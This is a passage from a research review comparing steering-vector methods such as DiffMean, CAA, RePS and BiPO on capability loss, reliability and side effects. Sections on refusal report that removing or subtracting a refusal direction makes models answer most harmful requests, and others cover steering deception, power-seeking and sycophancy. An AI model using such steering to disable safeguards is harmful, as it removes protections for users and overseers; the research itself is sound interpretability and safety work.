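Bao and colleagues give two reasons why a full-sequence vector such as DiffMean can't simply be applied to four prompt tokens. First, prompt-only and full-sequence steering work differently and need different directions. Their trained vectors for the two methods had cosine similarities below 0.25. Second, DiffMean doesn't supply a steering factor, so the user would have to search for one again.

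Neither reason comes from a test of DiffMean at these positions. The first relies on trained vectors, and the second concerns only efficiency. Still, computing a new DiffMean vector from the prompt tokens would not work with RePS's matched pairs. Both responses in a pair follow the same instruction, and the model reads from left to right, so its activations at the prompt can't depend on the response and the difference between them is exactly zero.

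Averaging would need prompts that differ, such as one that asks for the concept and one that doesn't. Bao and colleagues tested KV cache steering, which uses the difference between such prompts, on Qwen2.5-32B. The method alters the keys and values, the stored results that attention uses when the model processes later tokens. It scored 0.180, far below the trained vectors. But they took its strength from other models instead of tuning it, and the method acts on different parts of the model from DiffMean, so the result is only indirect evidence.

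### Damage to arithmetic and general knowledge

AxBench's instruction rating measures only whether an answer is on topic. To see whether steered models still answer correctly, Bao and colleagues tested vectors for 50 concepts on tinyGSM8K and tinyMMLU, short versions of the GSM8K word problems and the MMLU knowledge test. Every prompt included five worked examples.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B arithmetic | Gemma-2-9B arithmetic | Qwen2.5-32B arithmetic | Knowledge, same order |
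|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 54.0%, 74.0%, 74.0% |
| Prompting | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% | 53.7%, 62.1%, 63.8% |
| Language modelling, full-sequence | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% | 41.5%, 54.2%, 41.1% |
| Preference loss, full-sequence | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% | 37.8%, 41.3%, 39.2% |
| Language modelling, prompt-only | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% | 52.9%, 55.4%, 58.4% |
| Preference loss, prompt-only | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% | 51.3%, 56.2%, 59.2% |

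With full-sequence steering, the models could barely solve arithmetic problems. The choice of which tokens to steer had a much larger effect than the training objective. On the Gemma models, preference-trained vectors did more damage than language-modelling ones, but they also inserted the concept more strongly, so the extra damage may come from stronger steering.

By design, every vector in the test pushes an unrelated concept into the answer to a word problem, so some lost marks reflect this intrusion more than a loss of ability. When steered towards programming, Qwen answered a question about a sandwich order with Python code that would have computed the right total. Bao and colleagues marked such answers wrong because they didn't state the number. This can't explain most of the damage, because accuracy fell by only 4 to 18 points when prompts made the models include the same concepts.

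Prompt-only vectors have an advantage on the Gemma models partly because they hardly steer at all. The arithmetic prompts are about 1,000 tokens long, compared with around 20 in AxBench, and altering four tokens had much less influence on the answer. With the preference loss, prompt-only vectors had a concept rating of 0.36 on the 2B model, against 1.42 for full-sequence vectors, and 0.61 on the 9B model, against 1.35. The case for prompt-only steering is stronger on Qwen, where the concept rating was 1.02 against 1.28 and the overall score was higher than with full-sequence steering, though accuracy still fell by 18 points.

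Reducing the strength of a full-sequence vector protects accuracy but removes much of the control. Bao and colleagues measured both effects with preference-trained vectors on Qwen, using test instructions that told the model to avoid the concept.

| Vector | Arithmetic accuracy | Overall steering score against a contrary instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sequence, trained factor | 6.9% | 0.925 |
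| Full-sequence, 80% of the factor | 25.9% | 0.716 |
| Full-sequence, 50% of the factor | 77.6% | 0.141 |
| Prompt-only | 79.2% | 0.775 |

At half strength, the full-sequence vector preserved almost as much accuracy as the prompt-only one, but it could no longer override the instruction. On the Gemma models, the half-strength vector also failed to override the instruction, and it preserved less accuracy than the prompt-only one (28.4% against 50.3% on the 2B model, and 59.1% against 66.8% on the 9B model). The accuracy and steering scores come from different prompts. The contrary instructions were only about 50 tokens long, so the results don't show that altering four tokens would override an instruction in a long conversation.

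Attention patterns may help explain the difference. In a single example on Gemma-2-2B, with one concept and one prompt, full-sequence steering sharply reduced attention between words of the instruction, while the prompt-only vector left the pattern close to normal.

### DiffMean under a limit on capability loss

Bao and colleagues didn't run these ability tests on DiffMean. Raj offers evidence on CAA, the form of DiffMean computed from matched answers. He steered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in both directions on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and willingness to accept correction, giving 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

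For each behaviour and model, Raj first chose the layer where the vector had the largest effect on a set of validation questions. He then tried factors up to 2 in each direction and measured accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). He set the largest allowed drop in accuracy at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and accepted a factor only if the lower confidence limit for the change stayed within that limit on all three tests. Among the accepted factors, he took the one with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if none helped. He then fixed the choice and tested it on new questions.

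| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable factor | Passed again on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

To pass again, a vector had to change the behaviour in the intended direction and stay within the budget on all three tests. Across all the selected vectors, the probability of the intended answer rose by 12.4 points on the new questions, almost the same as the 12.5 points on the validation questions. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 vectors still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the permitted loss.

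The pass rate at 1 point is low, but the vectors that failed didn't necessarily do serious harm, because the criterion is very strict. Suppose steering changes 6% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower confidence limit for the change is still more than one point below zero, so the vector fails. Raj acknowledges that this uncertainty may account for some of the failures.

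The 3-point budget covered only three tests, and the vectors chosen under it lowered accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 10.24 points. Raj used only 64 questions, so the result for any single combination is imprecise, and the confidence interval excluded zero in just 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by an average of 6.63% on Wikipedia articles. It rose more when steering was stronger relative to the size of the activations (a rank correlation of 0.82).

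We can't conclude from these two studies that averaging is safer than preference training, even though the loss was 10 points with CAA and 73 to 90 points with preference-trained full-sequence vectors. Raj limited the strength to protect the models' abilities, while Bao and colleagues trained the strength only to insert a concept. Raj also steered behaviours that don't necessarily interfere with solving a word problem, used different models, and added the vector only from the start of the answer. Yang and colleagues used both methods to insert the same concepts into the same model, and DiffMean reduced fluency more than RePS while having a much smaller effect.

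## Reliability on refusal, character traits and other behaviours

On AxBench, RePS inserts unrelated topics into answers far more strongly than DiffMean does. Controlling refusal or sycophancy is different because the model already shows both behaviours some of the time. The vector only has to change how often they occur, using words the model would readily produce anyway.

This difference could help BiPO in particular, since its loss compares the steered model with the unsteered one. In the earlier example, the log-probability of the answer about enzymes started 200 below that of the neutral answer, and training almost stopped long before the gap closed. A sycophantic reply might start only 5 below an honest one. Closing that gap would reduce the factor that scales the gradient only from 0.5 to 0.38, so training would continue. If the reference model is what limits BiPO on AxBench, as Wu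 and colleagues suspect, BiPO should do better on behaviours.

The trained vectors in the studies below come from BiPO and related losses. They provide indirect evidence about training a vector on the model's outputs, but their scores can't substitute for those of RePS, which beat BiPO by a wide margin on AxBench.

### Average effect and inputs that move the wrong way

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun measured how consistently CAA works on 36 behaviours. He added each vector at layer 13 of the Llama 2 7B chat model, with a factor of 1. Every test question has two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. In one, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, and taking the 10 dollars counts as short-sighted.

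For each question, Braun subtracts the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. A difference of 0 means that the two answers are equally likely, and a difference of 1 makes the matching answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Write m(x) for this difference on question x. The effect of steering is then

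Δ(x) = m(x) with the vector − m(x) without it

The average effect is the mean of Δ over 500 test questions. Braun calls questions with Δ below zero anti-steerable, and their share measures how often the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

Suppose one vector raises m by 1 on all ten questions in a test. Another raises it by 3 on five of them and lowers it by 1 on the other five. Both have an average effect of 1, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 2 for the second, which has the opposite of the intended effect on half the questions.

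The share of anti-steerable questions counts a change of −0.01 the same as a change of −3. The average effect doesn't show how many answers changed either, because raising m by 1 reverses the model's preference only on questions where m started between −1 and 0.

### When the training examples disagree

Braun found that a vector is more reliable when the activation differences used to build it point in similar directions. CAA builds the vector by averaging the differences between paired activations, and Braun measured the cosine similarity between each difference and that average. Behaviours with higher similarity had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the differences pointed in widely scattered directions, some at right angles to the vector.

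A simple model illustrates why agreement matters. Suppose every paired difference has length 1 and a cosine similarity of c with the true average direction, and the rest of each difference is independent noise. The average of n differences then has a cosine similarity with the true direction of about

c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/n)

| Agreement c | 1 pair | 10 pairs | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
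| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

With enough pairs, the averaged vector is close to the true direction even when agreement is low. Braun's measurements fit this pattern. For most behaviours, a vector from 100 pairs had a similarity above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs, and the vectors for easily steered behaviours stabilised with the fewest pairs.

However, more data can't make the examples' differences more alike. If c is 0.2, only 4% of a typical difference's squared length lies along the vector, no matter how accurate the estimate is. The other 96% is change that that particular input needed and the vector doesn't supply.

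Changing the format of the examples didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven formats, which varied in whether the prompt included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer letter. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, but they performed about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

Braun concludes that a single fixed shift is too simple to represent some behaviours. If so, preference training can't fully solve the problem, because a RePS vector is also a single fixed shift. Training might still find a direction that DiffMean misses, or a better compromise between inputs that need different changes.

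### Two findings about separation

Braun also found that steering is more reliable when the positive and negative activations are well separated along the vector. The measure is

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical standard deviation within a class)

If the averages are 4 units apart and each class has a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 2. With a standard deviation of 8, d′ is only 0.5 and the classes overlap heavily.

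Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict this. They computed averaged vectors for 50 behaviours at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and found almost no correlation between separation and steering success (r = −0.045). With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which is compatible with a weak relationship but not a strong one.

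The two studies probably didn't measure the same thing. Bas and Novak describe separation in one place as the difference between the positive and negative activations, and elsewhere as a difference in trait scores, which would measure how strongly the example texts show the trait. Neither description mentions dividing by the spread within each class, as d′ does. In the example above, the distance between the averages is 4 in both cases, though the classes overlap far more in one of them.

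They also measured success differently. Bas and Novak used the trait score of the steered answers, while Braun used the change that steering caused. An already agreeable model can score high on agreeableness even if the vector does nothing. Both results can therefore be right, and d′ remains the more promising warning sign. But Braun tested d′ on two-option questions in one model, so it may not predict how well a vector works in free conversation.

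Bas and Novak also studied how the number of examples affects steering. For a vegan persona, vectors from larger datasets worked at higher steering factors, even though the raw difference between the positive and negative averages shrank as the dataset grew. The simple model above explains both findings. Averaging over fewer examples leaves more noise in the vector, which makes it longer. With c at 0.2, a vector from ten pairs would be almost twice as long as one from a very large dataset, and most of it would be noise. At the same factor, the vector from ten pairs pushes the model harder and in a worse direction.

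### Which behaviours averaged vectors control

For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined them with 20 questions. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the steered answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. For comparison, they also asked the model to adopt each behaviour in a prompt instead of steering it.

| Type of behaviour | Averaged vector | Prompt |
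|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The averaged vectors matched prompting on general dispositions but fell well behind it on personas and public figures. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to play Marie Curie. If so, DiffMean's low scores on AxBench, which mostly tests specific subject matter, would understate how well the method controls general traits.

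Their explanation may overstate the limits of steering, because the poor results for public figures could reflect the limits of averaging just as much. RePS reaches more than 80% of the prompting score in most AxBench settings, so a fixed vector can bring much specific content into an answer. Testing RePS vectors for the same personas would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The ranking of behaviours also changes within the study. When Bas and Novak varied the steering factor from 1 to 20, personas and style cues reached the highest trait scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. But in the table, personas rank below personality traits and misaligned behaviours. Public figures came last in both rankings.

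Steered answers can also match prompted ones on the trait score but be much less relevant and coherent. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance to the question and 49 for coherence, while prompted answers averaged about 80 and 88. If these averages include the strongest steering factors, they exaggerate the damage at a sensible strength, but a high trait score alone doesn't show that a vector is usable.

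### Refusal, bias and hallucination

Averaged directions can affect refusal strongly, but the effect depends heavily on how researchers apply them. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods that don't train a vector by gradient descent, on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It measured how far each method could weaken refusal and reduce social bias and hallucination (false or unsupported statements), and what else changed as a result.

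They define effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising accuracy from 80% to 84% therefore counts as an effectiveness of 20%. For refusal, the score is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, so high effectiveness means the model's safeguards are easy to weaken.

Three of the four methods in the table below start from a difference of means. CAA adds this direction to the activations, as in the rest of the steering discussed here, while DIM and ACE remove it in somewhat different ways. The fourth method uses principal component analysis (PCA) and adds the resulting vector.

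Siu and colleagues summarise each trade-off by dividing effectiveness by the typical size of the changes in other behaviours. Higher numbers are better, and a negative number means the method made the target behaviour worse.

| Behaviour and model | DIM (removes the direction) | ACE (removes the direction) | CAA (adds the vector) | PCA (adds the vector) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Gemma | – | 5.96 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
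| Refusal, Llama | 6.70 | 7.91 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Refusal, Qwen | 4.62 | 9.68 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Hallucination, Gemma | −0.66 | −0.96 | 0.04 | −0.79 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.76 |
| Hallucination, Qwen | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Bias, Gemma | 5.22 | 2.00 | −0.41 | 1.77 |
| Bias, Llama | 5.61 | 4.19 | 4.26 | 2.13 |
| Bias, Qwen | 6.88 | 2.15 | −0.05 | 5.31 |

On Llama and Qwen, DIM and ACE both achieved more than half of the possible change in refusal, while CAA had little effect relative to the disruption it caused. These results suggest that removing an averaged direction weakens refusal much more effectively than adding one does. Because all three methods use averages, the results don't show whether DiffMean in general is good or bad at controlling refusal.

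The comparison doesn't isolate that choice, however, because CAA also took its averages from multiple-choice examples and acted on fewer tokens. The search for settings may also have put CAA at a disadvantage. Siu and colleagues selected layers and strengths on validation data for every method, but they tried only whole-number factors from −3 to 3 for CAA. They also discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much, so a vector that needed a factor of 0.5 would have had no suitable option.

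Steering also works better for reducing refusal than for increasing it. Siu and colleagues didn't test steering towards more refusal, because earlier work had found that adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse all requests, including harmless ones. So a direction that can switch a behaviour off may not be able to increase it selectively.

Bias steering produced consistent but small gains, and its effectiveness was below 20% even where it succeeded. The models already did well on these tests, so they had little room to improve. The high ratios for bias in the table mostly reflect small side effects.

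Results on hallucination varied by model and by the kind of error. In Gemma and Qwen, steering could hardly reduce claims that no source supports, while in Llama, CAA and PCA improved accuracy by about half. PCA also made Llama contradict a supplied text less often. Siu and colleagues suggest that refusal has a sharp boundary that one averaged direction can capture, whereas hallucination covers several kinds of failure. They stress that their data can't confirm this.

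Increasing hallucination seems to be much easier than reducing it. In Bas and Novak's study, steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points compared with prompting. A model can write something false in many ways, but to make fewer false statements it must know the right answer or recognise that it doesn't.

Steering one behaviour regularly changed others. Siu and colleagues found the largest side effects in social behaviours such as sycophancy, and in moral and political judgements, while reasoning barely changed. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, which a test of hallucination alone would have missed.

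### Averaged vectors against BiPO

Cao and colleagues, who introduced BiPO, reported that it steered behaviours better than CAA's averaged vectors, but two studies from 2026 found more mixed results.

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) steered models towards 20 human values, such as achievement, tradition and concern for nature, using 200 pairs of answers for each value, with 90% for training and the rest for testing. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry et al., 2026) tested whether steering helps Gemma-2-2B answer questions about everyday customs in countries that share a language, such as Brazil, Portugal and Mozambique. The questions were multiple-choice or open-ended, and a language model scored the open-ended answers from 0 to 10.

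| Test | No steering | CAA | BiPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human values, choice of two answers, Qwen3.5-9B | baseline | +11.7 points | +8.9 points |
| Human values, choice of two answers, Llama-3.1-8B | baseline | +17.6 points | +6.3 points |
| Portuguese-speaking cultures, multiple choice | 26.2% | 42.8% | 31.2% |
| Arabic-speaking cultures, multiple choice | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.9% |
| Portuguese-speaking cultures, open-ended | 5.79 | 2.64 | 6.15 |
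| Arabic-speaking cultures, open-ended | 3.07 | 2.07 | 3.21 |

(The cultural scores are for questions that name the country.)

CAA won three of the four multiple-choice comparisons, and BiPO won both open-ended ones. This fits how each method obtains its vector, since CAA was designed around the point where a model chooses an answer, whereas BiPO trains on the probability of whole responses. A multiple-choice test alone therefore isn't enough to determine which method controls a model better in conversation.

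#### Human values

On Llama, CAA's gain was nearly three times BiPO's, so Abootorabi and colleagues' description of the methods as comparable fits only their Qwen results. If the gains were measured on the roughly 20 test pairs for each value, the whole test has about 400 questions. The methods would then differ by only 11 or 12 answers on Qwen, but by about 45 on Llama.

Both methods used tuned settings, but the choice of layer may have favoured CAA. Abootorabi and colleagues chose the layer where positive and negative activations were easiest to separate. This criterion suits CAA, whose vector is made from the difference between those activations, but the best layer for BiPO could be elsewhere. Choosing each method's layer by its steering performance would have been fairer.

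The answers also differ in ways other than the value. In most pairs, a person wrote the positive answer as an argument in favour of a proposal, and a language model wrote the negative answer as an objection to it. Any vector that makes a model prefer support to objection could therefore raise the score for every value. This could inflate the scores of both CAA and BiPO, each by an unknown amount.

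Abootorabi and colleagues also tested how steering towards one value affects the others. Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones opposite. On the Qwen base model, the similarities between CAA vectors had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the theory's predictions. The correlation for BiPO was 0.12 and not statistically significant. CAA's side effects also followed the theory more closely, as steering towards one value tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones.

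They interpret this as a sign that BiPO learns shortcuts that change the answers without representing the value. That is possible, but a vector that changed only its target value would also show no correlation. The result favours CAA for shifting a whole outlook in a way that resembles human psychology, but following the theory may be a drawback for someone who wants to change only one trait.

#### Cultural knowledge

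In Bounhar and colleagues' open-ended results, CAA scored below the unsteered model in all seven countries in the table's two language groups. This probably reflects the steering strength more than a weakness of averaging. On the Portuguese-speaking cultures, CAA scored 2.64, while a factor of zero, which leaves the model unsteered, would have scored 5.79. Either the factor used was far too strong for open-ended writing, or the vector would not have helped at any strength. Choosing the factor on open-ended answers would have kept CAA roughly at or above the baseline.

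Bounhar and colleagues found CAA very sensitive to steering strength. Its multiple-choice accuracy often collapsed at factors above about 0.5, while BiPO remained stable at larger factors. But BiPO's vectors might have been shorter, so that the same factor pushed the activations less.

BiPO's weak multiple-choice scores may be due to difficulty in optimising the vector rather than to preference training itself. Bounhar and colleagues also trained vectors with YaPO, which uses a BiPO-style loss but learns the vector in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. YaPO reached 44.0% on the Portuguese-speaking cultures, slightly above CAA, and 5.92 on open-ended answers. Its training loss also fell far faster than BiPO's, which was still high after 600 steps.

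YaPO can't be used to test the reference-free idea behind RePS. Bounhar and colleagues call YaPO reference-free, but its printed loss divides each response's probability by its probability under the unsteered model, as BiPO's does.

A further test covers hallucination, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and jailbreaks, where a user tries to get around a model's safeguards. CAA averaged 1.90, BiPO 1.68 and the unsteered model 1.65. CAA scored higher than BiPO on all four tasks, but about two thirds of its lead came from one of them. It is also unclear which vectors were tested. Bounhar and colleagues introduce the test as a check on whether the cultural vectors are too narrow, but later treat the results as evidence that YaPO can steer these behaviours. If the test used the cultural vectors, higher scores would be a side effect rather than a sign of successful steering.

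On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the baseline for both CAA and BiPO. This test used the vectors from the multiple-choice task, so it isn't a direct check of the ones that spoiled the open-ended answers. Even so, a stable MMLU score doesn't prove that a steered model still writes well.

### Vectors optimised from a single example

Difference-of-means gives a poor vector from a single pair of examples when a behaviour's examples disagree. In the simple model above, with agreement of 0.2, the vector would have a similarity of only 0.2 with the true average direction. Gradient descent can instead search for any direction that makes the desired answer more likely, so it doesn't have to follow that one difference.

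*One-Shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-Relevant Behaviors in LLMs* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2025) takes this approach. Abootorabi and colleagues call the method OPT and describe it as using gradient descent to raise the log-probability of the positive answer and lower that of the negative one. Like RePS, OPT trains on both answers, but it lacks the null intervention that RePS uses to test the removal of a direction.

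On human values, OPT gained 9.6 points on Qwen and 6.0 on Llama, close to BiPO on both models. It trailed CAA by 2 points on Qwen and nearly 12 on Llama. The same doubts about the choice of layer apply. These scores measure how the loss performs in that study's set-up, and they don't establish how well a vector from a single example would perform.

A vector trained on one example can also more easily pick up an accidental feature of that example. Suppose the only pair contrasts a flattering reply with a critical one, and the flattering reply starts with "Yes". A vector that makes the model start with "Yes" would reduce the loss even if it had no effect on flattery elsewhere. Averaging over many pairs cancels such features, and training on many pairs makes the vector less likely to rely on them. Using one example saves data, but the vector then needs to be tested on a wide range of new prompts.

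### A BiPO vector tested on people

BiPO can work well when researchers put enough effort into training it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used it to make Llama-3.1-70B more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking model expresses simulated emotion, shares supposed personal details and shows interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding one is cold and formal.

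They trained on 15,896 preference pairs, including multi-turn conversations, which is more than 200 times the 72 pairs per concept in AxBench. They compared 32 vectors from two model sizes and many layers, then chose one at layer 31 that steered strongly with little loss of coherence. In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily as the steering factor increased from −1 to 1, while coherence showed no significant linear trend.

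The training data may not be the only reason for the better result. Kirk and colleagues trained with a factor of 1 or −1, and Bao and colleagues say that training at this strength fails to produce effective vectors. But activations spread far more widely in Sadeghi and Becker's Gemma model than in their Llama model, so adding a vector of the same length with a factor of 1 could be a large change in Llama and a negligible one in Gemma. AxBench's BiPO results all come from Gemma, so they may understate how well BiPO can work on other models. The human-values study doesn't support this explanation, though, because BiPO trailed CAA by more on Llama than on Qwen.

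Kirk and colleagues chose steering over prompting because they wanted precise control that users couldn't override. In simulated conversations, users told the model partway through to change its style, for example to act more like a tool. With factors of 1.5 and −1.5, the steered Llama's relationship-seeking score shifted by less than 0.25 on a 1-to-10 scale, while the scores of prompted models fell by 3.9 to 4.5 points. The prompted models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so the models differed as well as the methods, but the unsteered Llama was also easy to redirect.

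This is strong evidence that a preference-trained vector can reliably control a character trait in a large model. The study mainly compared the vector with prompting, so it doesn't show whether an averaged vector from the same 15,896 pairs would have worked as well. Averaging would have taken much less compute, and with that many examples, the average would have had very little random noise.

The vector also increased sycophancy, which it wasn't meant to control, from 36.9% to 88.6% as the factor rose from −1.5 to 1.5. Most tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 2 to 5% of the baseline at factors between −1 and 1. Some of the rise in sycophancy may be unavoidable, because agreeing with users is one way to befriend them. Preference training rewards whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, so if the friendlier responses in the training pairs were also more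 agreeable, the vector would encode both traits, as would an average over the same pairs.

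## Whether the two methods find the same direction

DiffMean and a simplified version of RePS produce refusal vectors that point in quite different directions but control the model about equally well. That result covers only one behaviour. For AxBench's concepts, Wu and colleagues compared the directions of RePS vectors with those of vectors trained with a language-modelling objective, but not with those of DiffMean vectors. AxBench does test DiffMean vectors as detectors, and its results show that a direction can be very good at detecting a concept but poor at making the model produce it.

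### Recognising a concept

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues use a vector as a detector by taking its dot product with the activation at each token and combining the results into one score for the text. They test each concept on about 72 new texts. Some of the texts without the concept are deliberately confusing because they use a related word in another sense. For a concept about banking, one might describe a river bank.

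The measure of detection is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. If the texts with the concept score 5 and 3 and the texts without it score 4 and 1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
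|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE direction, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Language modelling, AxBench version | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| SAE direction, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

DiffMean has the highest detection score, though its lead over the probe and ReFT-r1 is not statistically significant. The probe detects concepts almost as well as DiffMean but steers less than half as well.

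The detection test is fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, scores 0.914. A direction can therefore do well by responding to a concept's typical vocabulary, whether or not the model uses that direction to generate text.

In the two SAE rows, choosing the feature that best separated the training texts raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. This test is less direct than the others because an SAE uses one vector to detect a feature and another to steer with it. A method can still detect and steer well. ReFT-r1, which is trained for both tasks, detects about as well as DiffMean and steers more than twice as well.

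In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues found that vectors trained with a language-modelling loss detect concepts better than RePS vectors, even though RePS vectors steer better. They had expected this because they hypothesised that the language-modelling loss finds directions closer to the meanings of individual words.

### Why a good detector may steer poorly

Detection depends on how activations differ between texts, while steering depends on how the output responds when an activation changes. Write g for the gradient of the log-probability of the wanted words with respect to the activation. A small push αv raises that log-probability by about

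α (g · v)

Neither the detection score, h · v, nor DiffMean's averages involve g, whereas RePS training does.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation records that the text has mentioned enzymes, but later layers don't use it to choose the next word. A higher second coordinate makes an enzyme word more likely to come next. In texts that mention enzymes, the first coordinate is higher by 4 on average and the second by 1, and both vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1.

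| Direction | AUROC | Effect of a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean, (0.97, 0.24) | 0.998 | 0.24 |
| Second coordinate only, (0, 1) | 0.76 | 1 |

DiffMean detects the concept almost perfectly because it relies on the first coordinate, where the texts differ most. It needs a push about four times as long to steer as strongly as the second coordinate alone, and most of that push has no effect. In a real model, few coordinates are completely unused, so that part of the push could easily disturb something else and make the text less fluent.

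AxBench's data may add to the problem, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept but not the ordinary texts without it. A vector that partly captures GPT-4o-mini's style would separate these texts well, but adding that style to an answer wouldn't insert the concept. The style also wouldn't help tell the deliberately confusing texts from those with the concept, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both. The difference in style can be only part of the explanation, since DiffMean still steered weakly when Yang and colleagues computed it from matched pairs by a single author.

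### Three vectors for refusal

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared the directions that different methods find for refusal. They computed a DiffMean vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, using the activation at one of the formatting tokens after the instruction. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, they also trained a language-modelling vector and a preference vector at the same layer as the DiffMean vector. The preference loss is the positive half of the RePS loss, without the null intervention.

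Each vector was added to make the model refuse harmless requests and subtracted to make it comply with harmful ones. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labeled the answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe.

| Model and vector | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers, JailbreakBench | Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no steering | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemma, DiffMean | 100% | 80% | 85% |
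| Gemma, language modelling | 97% | 84% | 83% |
| Gemma, preference | 100% | 80% | 82% |
| Llama, no steering | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Llama, DiffMean | 97% | 85% | 87% |
| Llama, language modelling | 100% | 83% | 88% |
| Llama, preference | 100% | 81% | 87% |

All three vectors work about equally well. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful prompts here, so differences of up to 4 points could easily be due to chance. Training has no visible benefit on this task, although it has a large advantage on AxBench. The DiffMean vector also does far better than the CAA vectors that Siu and colleagues added to weaken refusal.

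The comparison favours DiffMean in two ways. Cheng and colleagues chose the layer where the DiffMean vector worked best, and they trained the other two vectors on compliant answers to harmful prompts that they had generated with the DiffMean vector. The other two were therefore partly trained to reproduce DiffMean's effect. Using answers from another source, or choosing a layer for each method, might have produced different directions or better control.

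### How different the directions are

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their length:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarities between the refusal vectors ranged from 0.10 to 0.42, so only 1% to 18% of one vector's squared length lies along another.

These values are low but probably not due to chance. Llama's activations have 3,072 coordinates, and two random directions in a space that size usually have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. The vectors therefore seem to share a small component but mostly differ.

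Vectors this different can still have the same effect if later layers respond only to the part they share. For example, u = (1, 3, 0) and v = (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.1, but they produce the same output if later layers use only the first coordinate.

### Tracing the effect through the model

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the vectors work through the same parts of the model by looking for the circuit that carries each one's effect. A circuit is a subset of the connections between a model's components, here those that carry the effect of steering from the steering layer to the output. Each connection runs from the output of an attention head or feed-forward network to the input of a later component. Gemma has 8,790 such connections after the steering layer, and Llama has 124,441.

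A connection matters if setting it to its steered value in an otherwise unsteered model moves the prediction towards the steered answer. Testing every connection separately would take too long, so Cheng and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients at ten strengths between no steering and full steering. They averaged these estimates over every position in the response where the steered and unsteered models would choose different words, then built the circuit from the highest-scoring connections.

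The faithfulness test checks whether the circuit is sufficient. The researchers steer the model but hold every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. They then measure the difference m between the logit of the steered model's next word and that of the unsteered model's next word:

faithfulness = (m with the circuit only − m without steering) / (m with full steering − m without steering)

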